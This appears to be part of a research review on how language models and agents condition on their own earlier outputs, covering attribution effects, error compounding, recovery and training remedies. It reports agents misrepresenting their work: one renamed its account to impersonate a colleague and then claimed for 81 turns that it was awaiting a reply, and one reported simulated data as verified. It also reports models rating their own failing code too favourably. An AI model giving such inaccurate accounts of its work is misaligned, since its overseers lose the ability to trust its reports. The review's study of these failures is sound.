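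The measure also limits what the study shows about over-reliance. A reply counted as a correction only if it named the wrong claim, and models often recalculated without mentioning it. An agent that ignores its mistake without saying so has not relied on it, though it may leave a confusing record. With the claim only in its thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B named the error 17% of the time but reached the right final answer 77% of the time. With the memory label, it named the error 70% of the time and was right 80% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the memory label raised naming from 0% to 87%, while correct final answers fell from 70% to 57%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the external labels significantly changed final accuracy for either model.

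A further test did measure whether models adopted a wrong claim as their answer. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the wrong claim 83% of the time when it was in the model's own thoughts and 3% of the time when it came from outside. This result is hard to reconcile with the 77% of correct answers in the main test, though on its own it looks like strong evidence that the role label matters. The model's resistance to outside claims was also fragile, since one sentence telling it to treat the memory as truth and not verify it raised adoption from 3% to 70%.

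Models trained to reason before answering had less room to improve from relabelling. DeepSeek-R1 named and rejected the claim in every trial under every label, though each label had only 10 to 13 trials. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, still improved from 53% to 83% with the memory label. General warnings did not work as well as a label. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in only 3% of cases.

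*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) offers evidence for ordinary conditioning. Showing a model its earlier correct answer protected it from bad advice, whether the answer appeared as the model's own turn or as a quotation. Earlier wrong answers also made the model resist correction. It accepted a short note giving the right answer in 80.2% of cases when its earlier turn was absent, but in only 23.3% when its wrong reasoning was shown. Adding a justification to the note raised the second rate to 71.4%, so the model still responded to a good argument. The earlier reasoning is itself an argument for the wrong answer, and a model could give it weight regardless of who wrote it.

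### Saying whose answer it was

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) changed the stated author instead. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a sentence that attributed a different previous answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed to the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original one. The table shows how often this happened, with the three models that Wang and Koch treat as older listed first.

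| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

Every model committed more often to a position it was told was its own than to one from another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 points in the older models and 5 to 27 in the newer ones.

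To check whether the effect came from attribution or from other words in the sentence, Wang and Koch tested four models with and without the phrase "Note that" and the word "your". Across the four, the effect came from "your", but the models varied. GPT-4o committed in 81% of cases with both, 24% with "your" alone and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect, while neither wording had much effect on the two GPT-5.4 models.

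Other wording could matter far more than authorship. GPT-5.4 committed to the planted position in 12% of cases when the prompt presented that position as the model's previous answer, but in 85% when the prompt instructed the model to consider it. Newer models may have become less influenced by a supposed past answer but still respond strongly to instructions.

These results show that the stated author can change a model's judgement, but not that the change is a mistake. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and a model told that it has already considered a question has some reason to be consistent. The models had not written the positions attributed to them and had no way to detect this. The experiment therefore does not test how models treat text they did generate.

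Questions with right answers allow a stricter test. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt gave it advice supposedly from another model, or no advice, and let it change its answer. This prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the first answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

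A model's own answer should not make it more confident, because the answer came from knowledge the model still has. Suppose it gives option B a 60% chance of being right and then picks B. Reading that choice back should leave its confidence at 60%. If another model that is right 75% of the time also picked B, and its errors were independent, confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25} = 82\%$$

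Gemma did roughly the reverse. It was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could see its own answer, and had almost no error when the answer was hidden. But when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

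The overconfidence resembles an auto-suggestive delusion, but a model with that delusion should also have been swayed by the other model's answer, and Gemma was not. This difference is some of the best evidence that a model can give its own words special weight. Gemma did not simply ignore other models, since it switched 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it.

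Simple copying does not explain the result either. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real first answers, so its second answer still depended on the question. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see, but all of these models are now old.

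In more recent work, telling a model who wrote an answer often has little effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the reliability of identical answers on a seven-point scale. On average they gave an answer only 0.10 points more when the label said they had written it themselves than when it named a different model. In a corresponding test with wrong answers, the models corrected every one under both labels. The label may have the most influence when a model has little other evidence, as with a moral dilemma or a half-remembered latitude. Agents can often check their earlier claims against a file or a test result, so the label should influence them less.

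### A record of good or bad choices

An agent's history can also contain a record of its conduct, such as whether it took shortcuts or reported its mistakes. The earlier theory about careful and careless writers predicts that this record will affect the next choice, because the model can infer from it what sort of character is acting. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested a version of this prediction on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played a person called Alex, read about something Alex had done the week before, and then made an unrelated choice. In one case, a utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the model had to decide whether to return all of it, half or nothing.

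A good deed in the record raised the probability of the most moral choice compared with a neutral event. The increase was clear in five models, where it ranged from 1.8 to 9.7 percentage points. Bad deeds had weaker effects, none of them clear on this measure. The largest difference between a good and a bad record was 15.4 points, for Gemma 2 9B. When the record listed up to three events, more good deeds generally strengthened the effect. More bad deeds usually did little, though they made two models more likely to make the moral choice, a pattern that resembles compensation.

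La Cava and Tagarelli then attributed the same good deeds to someone other than Alex. This clearly weakened the effect in four of the eight models, as expected if the models were inferring Alex's character. But another person's good deeds still had a clear effect in three models. For Gemma 2 9B, Alex's own good deeds multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 2.8, and another person's by about 1.8.

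That remaining effect is hard to explain as an inference about Alex. It may come from a looser association, in which reading about something good makes a good choice more likely. Pleasant events with no moral content also shifted the choice in three models, and moral deeds had a clearly larger effect than pleasant events in only two. Both the inference and the association are ordinary conditioning on text. The models were playing a character whose past someone else had written, so the experiment cannot show whether they would respond differently to a record of their own actions.

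### Text the model really generated

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) varied all three kinds of ownership. In one task, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The researchers then calculated the chance that a working fix would be rated higher than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own code, this chance was 0.99 if the code appeared in a user message in a new conversation, 0.92 if the model rated the code in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 if it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for fixes that did not work.

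The role label alone did not cause this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its score stayed at 0.99 even when the code appeared in Claude's own turn. This comparison changes the rater as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found the bias strongest when the writer and rater were the same model. In a related task on insecure code, telling a model in a user message that it or another model had written the code had little effect, usually changing its average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

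The bias therefore seems to need both the model's own text and a position in the model's own turn, although in some computer-use scenarios, models also rated actions they had not generated as less risky when these appeared in their own turn. The model rated identical code more accurately in a user message, so it was able to judge the code. The bias may arise because the model recognizes its own writing, which would fit the earlier finding that post-trained models are less uncertain when they read their own answers. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues did not test agents over many turns.

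Rating a piece of work and accepting a correction to it are different tasks, however. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) looked for the same favoritism in revision and did not find it. Four models wrote drafts that broke a rule a program could check, such as a requirement to include a certain word. The researchers found an edit that the program confirmed would fix the draft without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

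Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these valid edits, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so authors were if anything slightly more willing to accept corrections. When authors rejected an edit, they cited a supposed flaw in it in 38 of their 39 stated reasons and a preference for the original in the other. An earlier pilot that changed only the stated author also found almost no difference. Models accepted 44.3% of edits to drafts described as their own and 43.5% of edits to drafts described as another model's.

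The design could still hide some favoritism, because the author and the comparison model were always different models. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% for author models, but from 8.8% to 43.6% for comparison models. If the comparison models were unusually strict, the author models' favoritism toward their own drafts could go undetected. Having the author model judge its own draft in a new conversation would remove this problem. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models and simple rules, and they say the sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points.

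Even so, the result makes it less likely that models are generally attached to their own words. In this experiment the models were given a specific correction, whereas in the coding task they had to find the fault themselves.

Some apparent self-preference may come from a model repeating an error rather than from ownership. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models checking answers to questions about medical images favored their own answers over those of other models, especially when their own were wrong. A model that misreads a scan once is likely to misread it the same way again, even if it doesn't know that the first answer was its own. Labeling the answer as someone else's or starting a new conversation with the same model would not help with such an error, so the check would have to come from a different model or from new evidence.

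## Error compounding in recorded agent runs

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, but this would happen even if errors never affected later steps, because a long run has more steps that can go wrong. Detecting self-conditioning in recorded runs therefore requires knowing what those runs would look like without it.

### Independent errors and the hazard

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance that it completes a task of $N$ steps is $p^N$, and the length at which its success rate falls to $s$ is

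$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the success rate falls to 80% at 22 steps and to 50% at 69. With $p = 0.999$, it falls to 50% only at 693 steps. Raising the per-step success rate by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

Here $N$ has to be the number of steps the task requires, which may be far fewer than the agent took. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, point out that an agent can spend 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. In their tests of GPT-5 and Claude models, planning and memory errors became dominant as tasks got longer. Some of the memory errors, such as forgetting a constraint, suggest that the agent used its history too little rather than too much.

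The formula $p^N$ assumes a constant hazard. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step $t$ (the chance of failing there after no earlier failure), the chance of getting through $N$ steps is

$$S(N) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_N)$$

A rising or falling hazard in a set of logs is not enough to show whether errors are building up, because the hazard also depends on which runs are left. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1% at every step and half have a hazard of 5%. The average hazard is 3% at the first step but about 1.5% at step 51, because most of the hard tasks have failed by then. The same effect could hide a hazard that rises within each run.

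### Why recovery matters

Errors that make new errors more likely do not change the chance of a flawless run. That chance is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{all earlier steps correct})$$

Every term describes what the agent does after a history without errors. If one mistake raised the error rate from 1% to 50%, none of these terms would change. Self-conditioning on errors therefore cannot lower the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins, and a benchmark of such tasks cannot detect it.

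When errors are more likely after earlier errors, a forecast based on the average error rate can be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent errs at 4% of steps that follow a correct step and 24% of steps that follow an error. Its long-run average error rate is 5%, which would give a $0.95^{20} = 36\%$ chance of completing 20 steps without an error. An agent that starts with a clean history has a $0.96^{20} = 44\%$ chance, because its errors cluster in fewer runs.

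Self-conditioning lowers the success rate only when the agent could otherwise have recovered. A simple model with three states shows how much recovery can matter. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent could still correct, and failed once the agent can no longer complete the task. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $a$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails with probability $f$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $c_t$ and $d_t$ are the probabilities that a run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps, then

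$$c_{t+1} = (1-a)\,c_t + r\,d_t$$

$$d_{t+1} = a\,c_t + (1-r-f)\,d_t$$

and the chance that the run has not failed is $c_t + d_t$. The table compares two recovery rates for runs that start clean, with $a = 5\%$ and $f = 10\%$.

| | Recovery rate 10% | Recovery rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated runs that fail before they recover | 50% | 11% |
| Flawless after 100 steps | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Not failed after 100 steps | 12% | 59% |
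| Steps until half the runs have failed | 36 | 132 |

An agent that conditions on its own errors would have a lower $r$ or a higher $f$. So would an agent working with a file it had damaged, since these parameters don't separate errors in the history from errors in the world state. The hazard can also rise without any change in the agent's behavior. At the lower recovery rate, it rises from 0.5% at the second step to 2.2% only because contaminated runs accumulate.

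Real recovery rates can be very low. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents took over computer tasks after an error had occurred. Across 2,250 starting points, they recovered in 4.5% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the test condition. When the error had spread beyond one application, no agent recovered without going back to the application where the error began. Much of the difficulty may have been in finding and undoing the damage, regardless of what the agents' history contained.

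A contaminated run can also look normal. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, used agents' logs to reconstruct what the agents seemed to believe about a task, then compared this with the benchmark's own records. In GAIA, agents often kept taking valid actions after their beliefs about the task had become wrong. In τ-bench's retail tasks, errors clustered more than independent errors would, which is consistent with self-conditioning but also with some stretches of a task being harder than others. In ALFWorld's household tasks, however, agents did not get strongly stuck in wrong beliefs.

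### How fast an imitator's mistakes can add up

Imitation learning has a well-known worst case for compounding. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own runs. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, then the policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

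$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps. The other appears because that mistake may lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the policy could keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would produce 0.1 on average.

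This kind of growth does not require errors to make new errors more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen in which each output builds on the one before. The expected number of wrong outputs is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this gives 29 wrong outputs. The formula follows if a slip turns a correct sequence wrong and the sequence stays wrong until another slip turns it back. The chance of a new slip is 1% throughout. Serval's counter behaved similarly when it stayed exactly ten too high.

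The bound describes the worst case, and Ross and colleagues show when the extra cost grows more slowly. Suppose $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches, and one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. Training on the expert's recordings does not guarantee a low error rate in the situations the policy reaches, so Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger.

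In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that recordings alone can be enough to avoid quadratic growth. They studied policies trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for next-token prediction. This loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Their analysis compares whole runs of the policy with whole runs of the expert, instead of adding up a separate error for each step. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the reward the policy loses compared with the expert grows at most linearly with length. If the maximum total reward stays the same for longer tasks, the bound does not grow with length. In simulated walking and an Atari game, the policies lost no more reward, relative to the maximum, on longer tasks.

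These results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. An expert who acts on facts missing from the record would violate this assumption. Errors can also still grow quadratically if the expert's actions are partly random, as a human writer's choices of words and commands may appear to be. The theory therefore allows language-model agents' errors to compound quadratically but doesn't require it.

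### Repeated runs of the same task

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked for compounding in logs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use applications such as calendars, email and online shops. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Comparing the successful and failed attempts within each of these combinations prevents differences between tasks and between models from distorting the result.

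Lee defines a task's usual tools as those that appear in more than half of its successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Each run gets a score for how closely its tools match this set:

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{usual tools that the run used}}{\text{tools in the usual set, the run, or both}}$$

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The gap was not clearly different from zero at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through a run, and became pronounced only near the end. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually from the usual path rather than by taking one wrong turn early on.

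A late gap could also result from failure. An agent that gives up before the last stage of a task never calls the tools for that stage, which lowers its score. Adjusting for run length left a gap of 0.053, but an agent can also miss the last stage in a long run if it spends its time elsewhere.

The evidence most relevant to self-conditioning comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. Lee tested whether an off-path call (one to a tool outside the usual set) predicted another, giving each run its own baseline. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would be off-path by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2), compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The effect was somewhat larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7).

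If anything, 22.7 points understates the association. Each run has only about 23 pairs, and fitting a separate baseline to each run biases the estimate downward when runs are this short. The usual correction raises it to roughly 29 points.

The correction does not show that one off-path call causes the next. "Off-path" describes only which tool was called, so an off-path call may not be an error. Suppose an agent decides to put its results in a spreadsheet when most successful runs use a text document. It opens the spreadsheet, fills it in, formats it and saves it, and all four calls count as off-path. One decision explains all four, and the agent might still choose a spreadsheet if the first call were deleted from its history.

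This could account for the whole association. Suppose, for example, that an agent makes off-path calls, meaning calls to unusual tools, on 5% of ordinary steps and on 70% of steps within certain subtasks. These subtasks last a little over three steps on average and take up a fifth of the run. Within a subtask or an ordinary stretch, each call is independent of the last. Overall, 18% of calls are off-path, but the rate is 41% after an off-path call and 13% after any other, a difference of about 29 points. Giving each run its own baseline does not remove this difference, because the agent moves in and out of these subtasks during the run.

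Lee also found that runs which left the path early already had lower adherence before their first off-path call. Lee takes this as a sign of continuous drift, but it could equally reflect a lasting difference between the runs, such as an unusual plan.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, build this alternative into a statistical model in which success depends on a hidden condition that persists and changes during a session. They contrast it with models in which earlier successes and failures directly predict later ones. Both kinds of model produce clusters of failures, and the hidden condition has no predefined meaning, so a good fit for the first model would not show whether the agent's own output created the condition.

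Lee proposes copying a run when it is 75% complete, letting one copy continue, and either resetting the other to the usual tools or prompting it to use them. This would test whether returning to the path improves success. To test for self-conditioning, researchers would also have to keep the world state the same in both copies and change only the record of the off-path calls.

### Where failed runs go wrong

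Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead traced failures to their origins. In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Its mistake had changed the simulated environment as well as its own history, and the log contained evidence that the message had gone to the wrong person.

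They then examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from their larger dataset, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of these runs, the fault came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

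In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

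This looks like over-reliance on earlier statements, but the study has no successful runs for comparison. Suppose that in 100 runs with an error and contrary evidence, agents act on the evidence in 80, and 75 of those runs succeed. In the other 20, agents ignore the evidence and fail. Agents then ignored the evidence in 20 of the 25 failed runs, or 80%, even though they usually act on it. Selecting only failed runs could partly explain why the evidence went unused in 88% of the study's runs.

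The records also depend on the judgement of Claude, which annotated every run. Wang and colleagues have not checked whether it agrees with human annotators who use the same instructions. Claude placed the first fault within one step of the existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, although the two labels have different definitions. An annotator that knows the run failed may also notice contradictions that were much less obvious during the run.

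Some failures had causes outside the agents. A content filter at the model provider stopped the agent in charge in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the larger dataset. In nearly all of these runs, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Because several agents exchanged messages, an agent that repeated a false claim was often relying on another agent's words.

The early faults are compatible with Lee's gradual drift because the two studies measure different things. An agent that reads the wrong spreadsheet near the start may use exactly the usual tools until its false assumption forces a detour. Wang and colleagues would place the fault early, while Lee's score would not change until the detour. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. In the three-state model, such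 runs become contaminated early and stay that way.

An early first fault is weak evidence that the fault caused later ones, however. If a run contains three independent faults at random positions, the median position of the first is

$$1 - 0.5^{1/3} = 21\%$$

of the way through. With four faults, it is 16%. Choosing the earliest fault that contributed to the failure therefore tends to give an early position even when no fault makes another more likely.

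### Trying again after a failure

If recorded errors cause new ones, an agent should do worse on a second attempt when it can still see the first. Yang's estimate that a failure multiplies the error rate per call by 7.1 implies that the chance of success falls from 76.1% on the first attempt to 11.3% on each later one. Yang reports that this model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but the fit doesn't test the model, because Yang calculated the 11.3% from the same published result that the model reproduces.

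It is also unclear whether failed attempts stayed in the history during later ones. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the source of the data, describes only "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue." Yang's recommendation to clear the history before every retry follows from the assumption that a recorded failure raises the error rate, so it cannot support that assumption.

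Differences in difficulty between edits could again explain an older result. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that a coding agent using GPT-4 Turbo had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a successful edit, but only a 57.2% chance after one failed edit. Suppose the agent can never make 9.5% of the edits and has a 14% chance of failing each attempt at the rest, however many times it has already failed. If it keeps trying, it will eventually complete 90.5% of all edits and 57% of those that fail the first time. The model is also too old for us to infer much about current agents from these figures.

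More recent results show that an agent's success rate does not always drop much after a failure it can still see. In *LEAF* (2026), Opus 5.5 controlled a robot and succeeded on 45 of 102 first attempts (44%). With its full history still available, it succeeded on 24 of the 57 failed tasks at the second attempt (42%) and 12 of the remaining 33 at the third (36%). We would expect some decline even without self-conditioning, since the hardest tasks remain. Any harm from the recorded failures must have been small, or the information in them must have largely made up for it. We cannot tell from these figures whether an agent with no history would have done better.

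Two direct comparisons found that a fresh history can change how agents fail without making them succeed. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted agents on a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, with the board restored to the same state each time. The same failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with the earlier history cleared and 16 of 18 with it kept. When the agent's own account of what had gone wrong replaced the usual restart summary, the failure recurred in 15 of 18. These differences could be due to chance, and no retry solved the puzzle. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context also changed the type of failure, but agents succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts without it and none of 20 with it.

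These results cast some doubt on Lee's prediction that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs. The estimate assumes that a restarted agent would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and that following it would make the agent succeed more often. However, the models could sometimes solve Lee's tasks, whereas the tasks in the restart experiments were nearly always too hard for the agents, so restarting had little chance to help.

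### Longer time horizons

Agents have kept improving at long tasks, which suggests that self-conditioning does not make long runs hopeless. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on the mostly software tasks used by METR, an independent evaluator. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

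If errors were independent and each step corresponded to a minute of human work, a one-hour horizon would require an error rate of 1.1% per step, and a 27-hour horizon would require 0.04%. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and a minute of human work may take an agent one action or many.

Models could also reach longer horizons by recovering more often. In the three-state model, raising the recovery rate from 10% to 80% moved the halfway point from 36 steps to 132, even though the rate at which clean runs became contaminated stayed the same. Better recovery might mean that models have become less prone to self-conditioning, or better at testing their work and repairing files. A harness that removes old errors from the history could also improve recovery.

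If the improvement comes mainly from fewer first errors, self-conditioning might not have changed. A model that makes few mistakes seldom has one in its history, so its reaction to mistakes has little effect on its average success. The largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect with clean histories but still did worse when their histories contained planted errors. A horizon that had stopped growing would have been equally ambiguous, because independent errors at a constant rate also limit the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

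## Whether training on its own trajectories cures the reliance

If agents rely too much on their earlier actions because they learned from records of other people's actions, then on-policy training should help. In on-policy training, a model learns from situations that its own actions led to, where its past actions are no longer evidence of what an expert knew.

In the braking regression, least squares gave the last action a weight of 0.76 because that action and the next one shared the expert's hidden factor. Suppose the policy drives instead, and the expert states at each step how hard they would brake. The policy's last action depends only on past signals, which are unrelated to the hidden factor. A new regression on these labels gives the last action a weight of 0 and the current signal a weight of 1.

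### Labels for the learner's own situations

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed for imitation learning, collects labels this way. The policy first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert in early rounds, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action they would have taken. The policy then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

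At the traffic light, the copycat policy was wrong only once in a 200-step recording. If the policy itself drives and keeps braking through 100 steps of green light, the expert labels all 100 steps "throttle". Repeating the last action is then wrong 100 times, so training no longer favors it.

A text generator trains on other people's words but then has to continue from its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. Scheduled sampling, a remedy from 2015, replaced some of the earlier words in training with the model's guesses. But the model was still trained to predict the next word of the original text, which might not fit after those guesses. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert responds to the situation the model actually reached.

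For a language-model agent, a stronger model can act as the expert, or teacher. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by a student and the teacher within each run and trains the student on the teacher's choices. It reports consistent gains on held-out software tasks. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) lets the student start a run and the teacher finish it. Soon after the switch, the previous action is again the teacher's, so the student could still learn to copy it in the later part of the run. Both methods aim to reduce covariate shift, and doing so could improve results even if the student had not been relying too much on its past actions.

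### Copying the most frequent action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured a form of copying before and after reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly chose one of ten buttons with unknown average payoffs, and each prompt listed its earlier presses and their rewards.

To test for copying, they generated histories of 2 to 10 random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 more times, and measured the probability the model gave to each button. They counted a choice as "frequent" only if it was the most common button in the history and did not have the best payoff so far. So whenever the model made a frequent choice, it passed over a button with a better payoff in the history.

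The share of frequent choices reached 96% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 but was 14% for the 27-billion version. The larger model mostly chose the best button it had seen and often left others untried. Schmied and colleagues compare the frequency bias to the copycat problem and suggest that it comes from supervised pre-training. Supervised pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, since the larger model had it too.

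They then trained the 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and choices. In histories with up to 10 repetitions, frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. Choices that were neither frequent nor the best so far rose from 8% to 35%, so the best button's share rose only from about 22% to 30%. The model copied much less, but it mostly switched to buttons with lower or unknown payoffs. Some of those choices may be useful exploration.

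The bias remained high when the history contained many repetitions. Training runs lasted only 50 steps, so the model had never produced a history with 100 repetitions during training. This may be why the improvement did not extend to such histories.

Supervised training on an expert's choices also worked well on this task. The expert was an algorithm that chose buttons using the counts and average payoffs in the visible history, and models trained to imitate it lost about as little reward as the algorithm itself. This fits the theory that imitation misleads a model when the expert uses information missing from the record, since this expert used only the visible history. However, the comparison used total reward and did not measure frequency bias.

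### The pull of a failed move at different training stages

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tracked a related tendency through the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model with published versions from each stage. The measure was again the corrective gain, which is negative when the record of a failed action makes the model more likely to repeat it. The failed actions were illegal or losing moves in three games.

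The gain was −0.52 per token after pre-training and about −0.42 after supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, brought it to −0.12, no longer clearly different from zero. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then changed it by only −0.03. The tendency was present before the model became an assistant, as a habit learned from other people's text would be, and it shrank mostly during DPO rather than reinforcement learning. These results come from one small model and one training recipe, so the particular examples used may matter more than DPO itself.

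The same study found that the sign of the effect depends on whose mistake is in the record. Across eight other small models, the average gain was −1.38 when the failure was planted and +1.34 when the failed move was one the model itself ranked highly. Without random sampling, the models would have played these highly ranked moves 66% of the time before the failure and 32% afterwards, so they would still have repeated many of their own likely mistakes.

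Gumaan also planned to test two models before and after reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but lacked the computing time for the second half. Before training, the record of an illegal move made both models more likely to repeat it.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Agents that haven't been trained to recover from their own mistakes often do it poorly. In *ReflectPO* (2026), which adds recovery examples to reinforcement learning, an AI judge found that Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks.

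Training on a history that contains mistakes could teach a model to make more of them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which trains models on reasoning problems, avoids this by leaving the mistaken part out of the loss. If $x$ is the problem, $e$ the model's own faulty start and $\tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_m$ the tokens of a successful continuation, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(\tilde{y}_j \mid x, e, \tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_{j-1})$$

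The model reads $e$ but is not trained to predict it, so it learns what to write after the mistake without learning to make it.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, applied the idea to agents that work on the command line. They saved the history and the machine's state after failed attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, had a stronger model finish the tasks from there, and trained Qwen on the successful continuations. In a second stage, they had the agent make 16 attempts to recover from each of a set of its own recent failures, and used reinforcement learning to favor the attempts that passed the task's tests.

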